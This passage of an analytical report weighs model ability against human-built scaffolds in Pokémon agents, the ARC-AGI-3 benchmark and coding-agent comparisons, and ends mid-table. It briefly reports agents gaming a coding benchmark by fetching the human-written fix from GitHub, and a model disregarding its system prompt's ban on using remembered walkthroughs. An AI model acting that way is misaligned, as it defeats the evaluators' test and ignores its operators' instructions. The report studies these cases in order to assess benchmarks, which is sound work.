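Continual Harness gives the model the job that Zhang had been doing. The agent starts with a generic system prompt and no helpers, skills or memories of its own. It does have a fixed set of editing tools that people wrote, and it can use them at any time. The process works like this:

1. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and a text map of the area around the player, and chooses which of eight buttons to press.
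2. After a warm-up period, and then at regular intervals, the same model takes on a second role as the refiner. It reads the most recent stretch of play and looks for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls, stalled objectives and missed chances to explore.
3. The refiner makes four passes over the scaffold. It first rewrites the system prompt in light of those failures. It then creates helpers for tasks that keep coming up and deletes ones that haven't been useful. On the third pass, it turns successful sequences of actions into reusable skills and repairs code that has crashed. Finally, it adds missing facts to the memory and corrects old ones.
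4. The game carries on from the same point, with the new version of the scaffold.

If H is the scaffold and p, G, K and M are its system prompt, helpers, skills and memory, then each refinement is

H(new) = H(old) ⊕ (Δp, ΔG, ΔK, ΔM),

where each Δ is the set of edits from one pass and ⊕ means applying them. The model's weights don't change.

Many automatic methods for improving prompts run a complete episode, revise the prompt and then restart. Continual Harness never resets the game, so the refiner can also deal with problems that appear only late in a run. This is closer to how a person plays, since a player stuck in a cave doesn't usually restart the game to apply what she has learned.

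### Minimal, self-refined and expert scaffolds

Karten and colleagues compared three scaffolds on Pokémon Red and Emerald. The minimal one had the screenshot, the text map, the buttons and a generic prompt. The self-refined one started with the same interface, and the model refined the scaffold during play. People built the expert one, which included a pathfinding program, a damage calculator, a chart of which types of Pokémon beat which, and a list of objectives.

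They counted the button presses each agent needed to reach successive milestones. On both games, the self-refined scaffold needed far fewer presses than the minimal one and closed more than half of the gap to the expert scaffold. That share is

share of the gap closed = (minimal − self-refined) ÷ (minimal − expert),

with each term a number of button presses. If the minimal scaffold needed 6,000 presses, the expert 2,000 and the self-refined 3,500 (invented figures), the share would be 62.5%.

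The expert scaffold kept its lead mainly inside gyms, where there is a lot of dialogue, and in battles that required planning several turns ahead. The refiner didn't reliably produce good helpers for either. It produced much better helpers for navigation, which account for most of the improvement over the minimal scaffold. The routes from the agent's best navigation programs were at first nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible ones, but soon less than 10% longer, after the refiner found and repaired failures in the programs during the same run.

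Much of the other text made no difference. The agents never used most of the skills they wrote, and agents that started from scratch rarely looked up their own memories. The size of a self-written scaffold is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps the model.

Karten and colleagues also let some agents start a new game with a scaffold saved from an earlier run. It is unclear whether this helped on Pokémon Red, because the paper gives conflicting accounts. In the main text, they report that agents that inherited a scaffold and kept refining it were more efficient at every milestone than agents that started from scratch. In an appendix, they report that the agents with inherited scaffolds fell behind, and eventually did worse than the minimal scaffold, after they stopped using the inherited helpers. Only about 6% of these agents' helper calls were to inherited helpers.

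For Emerald, the table shows the median for how much of the route each agent completed and for its model usage fees. The route had 31 milestones, ending with the third gym, and each run lasted 24 hours.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Self-refined scaffold | Version of the self-refined scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 | Started from scratch |
| Gemini Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 | Inherited, then refined further |
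| Gemini Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13% for a similar or higher cost | All three versions tested |

A third version, not named in the table, inherited a scaffold and left it unchanged. With Pro, the two versions that inherited a scaffold completed 96% to 100% for $110 to $140. With Flash, results varied more from run to run for the other two versions than for the one whose Flash results are in the table.

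The samples are small, with at least three runs per condition, so a single unusual run could move a median considerably. One milestone is about 3% of the route, so Flash's apparent gain is one milestone and Pro's is less than one. Karten and colleagues' results for Pro's cost and Flash-Lite's decline are more convincing. Pro's cost fell by about 40%, and Flash-Lite's progress fell in all three versions, from about six milestones to between one and four.

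### Who deserves the credit?

Pro nearly finished the route without the refiner. The minimal scaffold gave it a generic prompt and left it to decide where to go, which is close to just stating the task. A better scaffold could have raised its median by at most two percentage points. For this model and this part of the game, the prompter gap had almost disappeared in completion, but it remained in cost and the number of button presses.

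This looks very different from the near-zero result without a scaffold in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, but even the minimal scaffold helped Pro by giving it a text map. A program reads the map from the emulator's memory and marks walls, walkable squares, people and objects. Karten and colleagues explain that the map makes up for the models' poor spatial reasoning and mostly contains what a human player could see. It also includes a few squares just beyond the edge of the screen. All three scaffolds in their comparison had the map, so the results don't show how far Pro would have got without it.

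In the terms used earlier for human plans, the text map informs the agent, while the refiner mainly guides it by making the model review its mistakes and revise its instructions. The model comes up with those revisions itself, and Pro deserves the credit for the navigation programs it wrote and repaired. But people decided to add a refiner, and they chose how often it should run, what signs of trouble it should look for and which four parts of the scaffold it should revise.

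Those choices contain no solutions to Pokémon puzzles, but they draw on people's experience. Zhang and others had watched Gemini play for thousands of hours, and Karten and colleagues designed the refiner to deal with the kinds of failure they had seen. Their role is like that of a tutor who stops giving answers but still tells the child every ten minutes to check for common mistakes. The tutor still deserves some credit for the child's success, but less than before.

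Letting a model write its own prompts doesn't always help. Flash-Lite received the same refiner and the same four passes as Pro, but it did worse than it did without a refiner. The plans it wrote for itself were poor. Karten and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain level of ability before this kind of refinement works.

Flash-Lite both played the game and refined the scaffold, so the experiment can't show whether it wrote bad instructions or failed to use decent ones. Telling these apart would require giving it a scaffold written by a stronger model, as other researchers have done on different tasks.

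Karten and colleagues then trained the weights of Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, on Pokémon Red. Before training, Gemma didn't get past its starting milestone. They first trained it on recorded play by a Gemini model. Next, they had it play 256 steps at a time inside a scaffold that was still being refined, while one Gemini model scored its play and a stronger one supplied better responses for the weak stretches. They trained Gemma on these corrections, and it resumed play from where it had stopped. Gemma advanced through the game over many rounds, but much of its progress was due to the Gemini models that taught it.

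Developers can also limit how much of the scaffold a model can change. *Prime Agent* (2026) adopts the editable notes, memories, skills and helpers from Continual Harness, but the agent can't rewrite the base prompt. An agent like this may write most of the text in its scaffold while people control its basic instructions.

### Fewer aids and remembered walkthroughs

Stronger models have since needed much less help from people. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Zhang's Gemini agent finished Blue again in early 2026 without the text map, the route helper or the boulder helper, though it could still write its own navigation programs.

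Claude Opus 4.7 finished Red in May 2026. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had spent months stuck in the cave with the boulder puzzles because it didn't recognise the switches. Before the new run, Hershey added two tools, one for zooming in on the screen and one for saving screenshots. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming, so the zoom tool wasn't the decisive hint. Hershey had also removed several aids over time, including a second Claude that criticised the first, but he now let the model press more buttons in one turn. Nobody knows how the older models would have done in the new scaffold, so it is hard to measure how much of the improvement came from the model.

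In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Anthropic didn't publish the scaffold, so a blogger built one with two tools, one for pressing buttons and one for keeping notes, and described the result in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns and $65.40 in fees, which supports Anthropic's claim for the early part of the game.

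The blogger's logs also show that Fable 5 had help that no scaffold provided, because it evidently knew the game's story already. Early in the game, the player has to collect a parcel for a professor. At 141 turns before it received the parcel, Fable 5 wrote down which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. The system prompt had told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games.

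The internet has many walkthroughs of these games, so a model can start with a good plan that someone else worked out. Its memory of the order of events and the location of important items is much better than its memory of individual puzzles. Opus 4.7 had surely read about the boulder puzzles, yet it took nearly a day to figure out that it should keep pushing one boulder to the left.

A person who finishes a game after reading a walkthrough has shown that they can finish that game, and so has Fable 5. But the walkthrough's author did much of the planning, so for both the person and the model, finishing is weaker evidence of how they would plan in an unfamiliar game. The best test would be a game that nobody has written about. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of such games and also bans hand-built scaffolds.

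## ARC-AGI-3: a benchmark that excludes hand-built scaffolds

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes tests of general reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. A small studio inside the foundation invented 135 games for it and tried to make each one different from existing video games and from the others. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, and his colleagues describe how it works in the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

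The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on concepts that people understand without special knowledge, such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules the player has worked out so far. ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and considered it for the benchmark only if at least two finished it on their first attempt.

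The score depends on how few actions a system needs compared with people. For each level,

level score = (actions a typical successful human needed ÷ actions the system needed)².

If the human needed 10 actions and the system needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the system earns 0.01, or 1%. With 20 actions it would earn 25%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a cap limits the reward for beating the human figure. Thinking is free, because only actions in the game count. (In official runs, ARC Prize stops a system that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The system in the example would have to stop after 50 and would earn nothing.)

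Because the ratio is squared, blind searching earns almost no credit, even if it succeeds, as it would if Nora opened her safe by trying every combination in order. To score well, a player has to work out the rules quickly and then act on them.

### The March rule and the common prompt

ARC Prize decided in March that its official leaderboard would test models without a scaffold, because it wanted to measure the AI system's general intelligence and not the human intelligence built into a program for playing these games. The rule excluded both scaffolds written by people who had studied particular public games and scaffolds with strategies for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. The human testers had received no briefing, and ARC Prize wanted models to start from the same position.

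Every model received the same short system prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It continued with a request for an action, a statement that the program would carry out the last action in the reply, and the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

This is close to a plain statement of the task, but it also tells the model that it is in a game and that winning is possible. A similar assurance helped the poem-writing agents. The human testers had one too, since ARC Prize paid them $5 for every game they finished. From the sentence about the next turn, a model could also infer that it can leave itself notes.

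The original prompt only hinted that a model's text would carry forward, and some models missed this. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (June 2026) explains that GPT and Gemini models had often replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1", while other models thought aloud in their replies. The foundation rewrote the prompt to say outright that the text would carry forward. It didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000, so nobody knows how much the new wording would have helped them. But whether a model prompted itself at all could depend on how clearly a person had told it that this was possible.

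ARC-AGI-3 still used a very thin scaffold, a program that showed the model each grid, picked the action out of the model's reply and kept a record of earlier turns. On Harding and Sharadin's fixed-point view, this program would count as part of every model because it was the same for all of them. ARC Prize gave the models no tools, but acknowledged that a company's system might use its own tools before replying.

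### TR87, BP35 and a recording

To justify the rule, ARC Prize cited an experiment from before the launch. It had hired researchers to build general scaffolds, with three public games to practise on. A team at Duke University let the model run Python code on the record of its own moves, so it could look up earlier events without having hundreds of grids in its prompt. On a variant of a game called TR87, this scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold.

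ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the grids and use the controls, since otherwise no scaffold could have brought it to 97.1%. That seems right. ARC Prize also concluded that a scaffold's success on games its authors have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the 97.1% as a result on a known game and the 0% as a result on an unfamiliar one.

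But when the Duke researchers built the scaffold, they had access to only three practice games from the public set, LS20, FT09 and VC33. The scaffold therefore carried over to one new game, TR87, but not to another, BP35. The team's entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* gives an average of 50.2% over all 25 public games. Perfect scores on the three practice games would have contributed only 12 percentage points of that, so the agent must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22.

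The prompter gap for TR87 was at least 97 percentage points. The Duke team deserves credit for the idea of searching the record with code, which Opus had no way to try on its own. Opus still had to decide what to search for and discover the rules of a game the team had never seen.

ARC Prize also released a program that replays moves recorded from human players. It scores 100% on the public games, and the foundation listed a version of it on the community leaderboard, at 95.3%, as the "Human Intelligence Harness". Any model connected to this program would get the same result, much as with the prompt that told a model to answer 57 whatever the question. The program would have no moves to replay on a game that nobody had recorded.

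### The dispute over Symbolica's 36%

Most scaffolds lie somewhere between the common prompt and the recording, and people disagree about where to draw the line. On the day of the launch, the company Symbolica announced a score of 36.08% on the public games, using Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares this with 0.25% for the same model without the scaffold. The run with the scaffold cost $1,005, against $8,900 without it. In Symbolica's scaffold, one copy of the model gives tasks to other copies and receives short summaries from them, but does not play the game itself.

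In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the commenter lairv said that the scaffold's makers had called it general. Chollet answered, "It is 100% ARC-AGI-3 specific though, just read through the prompts". A former developer of Agentica, the toolkit the scaffold was built on, replied that the toolkit was general but that each application of it needs its own interface and instructions. The developer found it interesting to see what an agent could do with a good interface, "short of telling the agent any solutions". Another commenter called the ban arbitrary, arguing that any use of tools requires a scaffold and that ARC Prize had never defined which scaffolds were acceptable.

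Symbolica had already tried its scaffold on the three games that ARC Prize released early, but it averaged 34% on those and 36% on the other 22. So it hadn't fitted the scaffold to the early games in any way that raised its scores on them. Its agent also scored 69% on TR87 and only 0.2% on BP35, much like Duke's. Since the two teams got similar results from different scaffolds with the same model, the more likely explanation is that BP35 was harder for Opus 4.6.

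Chollet's objection still applies, because it was about games of this kind, not particular ones. Someone who writes instructions for exploring an unknown ARC-AGI-3 game has done some of the work that the benchmark is supposed to test, even if the instructions contain no solutions. The commenter is also right that no model plays without a scaffold. How much credit the model deserves depends on whether the scaffold only passes text back and forth or also contains ideas about how to play.

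Later entries on the community leaderboard contain more such ideas. One of them, Retrodict, makes the model check any theory about the rules against everything it has already seen before it takes another action. Its author reports 99.9% on the public games. The model comes up with the theories itself, but it tests them because the scaffold requires it to. A version of Continual Harness, the self-refining scaffold from the Pokémon experiments, scored 20.5%. Entries can use different models, so these scores don't show which scaffold is better.

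### Why there are now two harnesses

By July 2026 the thin official scaffold had itself become controversial. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, yet it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reviewed the model's attempts and explained the result in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and visible notes, so the model had to work the game out again at each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began dropping the oldest turns.

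OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it excludes company-specific settings from its official scores to keep comparisons between models fair.

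In early September, ARC Prize began to report both kinds of result, starting with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep, and shows how models compare when all are given the same minimal support. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations, and shows how well a model does with the memory features its own company designed. The Standard harness is essentially the March arrangement under a new name, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* counts Sol's 7.8% as a Standard score.

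The same article criticises a comparison that spread widely in September, between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, while Sol's came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize tests companies' models on its semi-private games. The best model scored 0.5% on them in March, and the latest scores are much higher. Figures for the newest models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and from ARC Prize's *Results*.

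| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(The official results page doesn't name the harness for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it must be the adapter, since 81.2% is the model's Standard score.)

The ranking depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard one and GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter, and Argon almost catches up with Fable once it can keep its reasoning. The adapter only preserves the model's own earlier reasoning. It gives the model no facts about the game and no advice on how to play, so the difference between the columns is not a prompter gap, in which the companies' engineers supply what the models lack. ARC Prize's human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, and erasing it after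 every move would have been a poor test of whether they could play. The adapter score is therefore as good as the Standard one for judging whose ideas won the game.

The Standard harness also tests whether a model identifies and writes down what it will need later. ARC Prize reasonably expects a future general intelligence to do this. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists three changes to make to parts of a puzzle, in order. This is a very pure form of self-prompting, because nobody told the model what to record or how, and only the notes carried its reasoning over to the next turn.

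Astra's results suggest that a model's score can depend heavily on what it writes in its visible replies. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with private reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with private reasoning set to low, possibly because without private reasoning it did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting.

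### Does success on unseen games show whose ability it is?

ARC Prize based its case for the rule on transfer, meaning success on games that neither the model nor the scaffold's author has seen before. A test of transfer rules out the crudest ways of importing human work, such as the replay program or a scaffold that contains the solution to one game, because these fail on new games. But a scaffold can transfer very well and still contain the decisive idea. A system prompt that states the rule about nine, for example, would supply that idea for any number of new ledgers.

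The foundation's competition supports this. Entrants build systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize scores them on the fully private games. Tufa Labs, which led at the end of June, used a small open model that played by writing and running Python, in a scaffold that ARC Prize (2026) likened to Duke's. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. Nobody on the team had seen those games, so preparing for this kind of game evidently helps with new ones, and the March claim that engineered scaffolds don't transfer to unseen games was too strong.

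Success on unseen games is better evidence about the model when the scaffold stays thin. With the Standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% between March and November. ARC Prize clarified one prompt in that period, but the change came before most of the increase and can't explain a rise of 80 points. The models had become much better at working out the rules for themselves. In its June analysis, ARC Prize describes how Opus 4.8 solved the first three levels of a game, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, trying five theories that contradicted one another. GPT-6 Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

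A company could also prepare a model for ARC-AGI-3 by generating large numbers of similar games and training the model on them, even if the test games were kept secret. Chollet and his colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 once used the number code those benchmarks use for colours, in which 3 stands for green, although its prompt hadn't mentioned it. A model trained this way would still choose its own moves in ARC-AGI-3, just as R1-Zero chose its own steps in an AIME problem, but we would learn less from its score about how it plans in a situation that is new to it.

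ARC Prize looks for signs of this by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the two sets also differ in difficulty. ARC Prize's technical report called the public games materially easier, but its *Official Testing Policy* now calls them the harder set. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones. Without knowing which set is harder, we can't tell how much of that difference came from familiarity.

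A more demanding test is whether the same support helps with a different kind of task. Instructions for exploring grid games wouldn't help an agent repair a web server, but a memory that keeps the agent's reasoning should help with both. OpenAI's two settings pass this test because the company built them for ordinary conversations and for programming, and only later tried them on ARC-AGI-3. What the model achieves with that memory is mostly due to its own ability.

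## Coding agents: the same model in different scaffolds

Researchers can compare scaffolds more directly in programming than in games, by running one model on the same tasks in several scaffolds written by different people. If the model's score hardly changes, features unique to one scaffold can't explain much of its success, though ideas that all the scaffolds share still could.

Many of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports about open-source software. An agent gets a report and a copy of the code, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it hasn't seen. The report usually describes a symptom, so the agent has to find the fault and work out a repair.

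### From 100 lines of code to a commercial product

For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding scaffolds and found that each divides into the same seven parts. These parts run the agent's loop, assemble the prompt and send it to the model, provide tools, manage the agent's memory, limit what the agent may do without permission, start helper agents, and let users add their own features.

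mini-SWE-agent, which comes from the makers of SWE-bench, manages with about 100 lines of Python and has no helper agents. Its only tool is bash, a standard command line where the model can type any command to search the code, change it or run it. Every command and its output stay in the prompt, and the attempt ends if they outgrow what the model can take in. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial scaffold, has 43 separate tools, summarises long conversations, and can start further agents. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, counted the instructions and tool descriptions that each scaffold sends with every step. Claude Code's came to about 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's to about 800.

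SWE-bench has a "Bash Only" leaderboard on which every model uses mini-SWE-agent, for much the same reason that ARC Prize has its Standard harness. But Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that such a score holds only for that scaffold. Measuring how much the scaffold matters requires running the same model in different ones.

### Changing the scaffold and changing nothing

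An agent's results vary even when its model and scaffold stay the same, because the model's choice of words is partly random. Liu and Han cite ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified, with scores that differed by up to 6 points. Most earlier comparisons included only one run of each combination of model and scaffold, so a higher score could have come from a better scaffold or from luck.

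Liu and Han of Shandong University therefore repeated many of their runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source product OpenCode, without internet access. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which take people more than an hour each, and four also attempted 447 others. The table shows the share of this larger set that each of the four solved, with two figures where there were two runs.

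| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (on 391 of the tasks) | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 66.6% | 69.7% |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold reversed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold, while changing the model reversed 26%. The agents' edits followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means two attempts changed exactly the same files, reruns scored 0.80, attempts in different scaffolds 0.79, and attempts by different models 0.74.

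This is good evidence that an agent's approach to a bug comes mostly from the model. The evidence is weaker for any one model on the hardest tasks, because with only 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would show up only about half the time. Opus 5.5 also solves so much of the larger set that no scaffold could have added much.

*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports results from an earlier version of the study, which covered five models. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored within five points of each other, and OpenCode trailed by up to nine. The cost per task varied up to threefold. Liu and Han later added two models. With one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, that model did about equally well in both of these scaffolds.

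OpenCode probably did poorly with Qwen3.8-27B because of how it handled response limits. Providers and scaffolds limit the length of a single response. When Qwen reached the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of them failed. A prompt to continue contains no information about the bug, but it may have raised Claude Code's score by several points.

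The cost differences also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest on the hardest tasks. With Opus 5.5 the difference was under 10%.

Before Liu and Han blocked internet access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the original human-written fix from GitHub. Zheng, Han and colleagues found a similar leak in another benchmark, where the copies of the code still contained later changes. When they removed these changes, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points. An agent may have thought of looking up the fix by itself, but the programmer who wrote the fix deserves most of the credit for it.

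### Averages that hide differences

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, avoided this problem by using private company code and programming-contest problems that appeared after the models' training data ended. Two models each attempted 80 tasks twice in their own company's scaffold and twice in deepagents, which works with models from any company. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. Opus therefore scored 1.25 points lower in its own company's scaffold (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5), while GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher (−4.4 to +6.9). Both intervals include differences large enough for a user to notice.

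For Opus, the small average conceals two larger differences. Anthropic's scaffold did 9.0 points worse on the 61 tasks from company code and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest problems:

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) ÷ 80 ≈ −1.2.

With more contest problems, the same two effects would have produced a clear win for Anthropic's scaffold. But Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and 19 problems is a very small sample. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both scaffolds, so it showed no such pattern. The average also depends on how Arjmandi picked the 80 tasks. In a first round, the two companies' own agents had disagreed on 24 of 256 tasks, and all 24 went into the final set.

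Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source scaffolds with two models on 50 command-line tasks. The same model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and even the 8-point gap had an uncertainty interval that reached zero. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest. These counts come from the scaffolds' own records, and the scaffolds don't all count tokens the same way. Arjmandi had to withdraw an earlier set of cost figures because the software had counted some tokens twice. A 40-fold difference is too large for double counting to explain, though the exact figure may be off.

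The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and each scaffold's pattern held with both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. The turn limits explain some of this, since OpenCode had none and the other two stopped at 40 turns. In the ledger example, the model seemed to decide when to stop, within a limit that the scaffold's author had set. These results suggest that scaffold authors influence that decision more than a reader could tell from a log.

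### A patch that would not apply

Other studies report much larger effects. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the open model GLM 5.1 on 350 tasks, using the same scaffold, OpenClaw, with two different adapters (the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark). The model solved 19.3% of the tasks with one adapter and 71.2% with the other, averaged over three runs. (An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%, the figures people usually quote.)

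With the bare adapter, GLM had to write its changes as a patch, a text that lists every altered line with exact line numbers and some surrounding code. The benchmark couldn't apply 69.1% of these patches. With the full adapter, GLM edited the files directly and a program produced the patch. Fewer than 1.5% of those patches failed to apply.

Fixing the patch format could explain about four-fifths of the rise. With the bare adapter, 30.9% of the patches applied and 19.3% solved the task, so about 62% of the patches that applied were right. If the patches that failed to apply had been right equally often, fixing the format alone would have raised the score to about 61.5%. The true share may be smaller, because hard tasks probably need longer patches, which are easier to get wrong.

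So GLM had apparently repaired many bugs but got no marks for them because its repairs weren't in a form the grader could read. The people who wrote the full adapter deserve credit for the higher score, but they didn't tell the model how to repair anything.

Faulty adapters don't explain every large difference. Zheng and colleagues also tested seven scaffolds with a proper adapter for each. The best and worst scaffolds were 10 points apart with GLM 5.1 and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash. GenericAgent, a scaffold designed to save tokens, came last with all three models, just behind a version of itself that a program had revised. Without these two, the gaps between best and worst shrink to about 4, 6 and 10 points. Hermes Agent came first with all three models, so some scaffolds may be better in general, even though Liu and Han found no consistent winner among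 the scaffolds they tested.

GLM-5.2's score reportedly ranged from 23.2% to 52.4% across ten scaffolds, but this result is harder to judge. It comes from ClawBeat's *Fryday #8* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a blog post. The summary doesn't identify the original study or describe the adapters. It adds that the scaffolds' ranking with GLM-5.2 had almost no relation to their ranking with a second model. That pattern fits poor connections between particular models and scaffolds better than it fits some scaffolds containing better ideas about programming. On a revised version of the same benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the scores of GLM-5.3, a later model, were within one point of each other in three scaffolds. The swing for GLM-5.2 may still be real, but it is weak evidence until someone can check how the test was run.

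The scaffold can also matter when the model has little room for context. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens at a time. Managing that space better raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. When the model had plenty of space, results on the same benchmark were similar with and without this change.

### Do stronger models need less help?

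*Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, a blog post by micjm (November 2026), suggested that the best models lose little outside their own company's scaffold. It used data from Ramp, a business software company that had run models both in their own companies' scaffolds and in a generic one with only bash. micjm compared the change in score for 13 models with their results on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index, and listed the scores of the three that lost most and the three that lost least.

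| Model | Index | Company's scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across all 13 models, the index accounted for about 30% of the variation in the change (p = 0.051). That is suggestive, but Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index and lost very different amounts. OpenAI made the two models that lost most and Anthropic made the two that did best, so the pattern could be due as much to how each company trains its models as to how strong the models are.

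Some other results are consistent with micjm's. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests about the same code, and no scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 did as well in one of the richer scaffolds as in mini-SWE-agent, whereas the small GLM-5.3-Flash did 29 points worse in another. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in the OpenCode scaffold but 30.8% in Cline, while the full GPT-5.4 scored only 3 points lower in Cline. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), a single scaffold matched or beat 61 of 66 scores that companies had published for their own models.

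Strong models can still do better in one scaffold than another, especially on jobs larger than a bug repair. *Zero2Repo* (2026) tests agents on building whole programs from scratch. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of the 17 tasks in one scaffold and 12 in the other, and Opus 5.5 completed 14 and 11. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the gap. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests code for video games, found that every model in its scaffold comparison did best in Claude Code. The case for generic scaffolds is good for ordinary bug repairs, which models have had the most chance to practise, but much less certain for other work.

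### Dividing up a score

Such comparisons are hard to turn into shares of credit. Suppose an old model in an old scaffold scores 20. A better scaffold alone raises the score to 50, a better model alone raises it to 60, and both together raise it to 65. The combined gain is 45 points, but the separate gains of 30 and 40 add up to 70.

The better scaffold's share of the improvement depends on whether we add it before or after the better model. It adds 30 points if it comes first but only 5 if it comes second, because the two improvements overlap. Perhaps the scaffold reminds the agent to run the tests, which the better model does anyway. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging the scaffold's contribution over all possible orders.

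| Order | Scaffold's contribution | Model's contribution |
|---|---|---|
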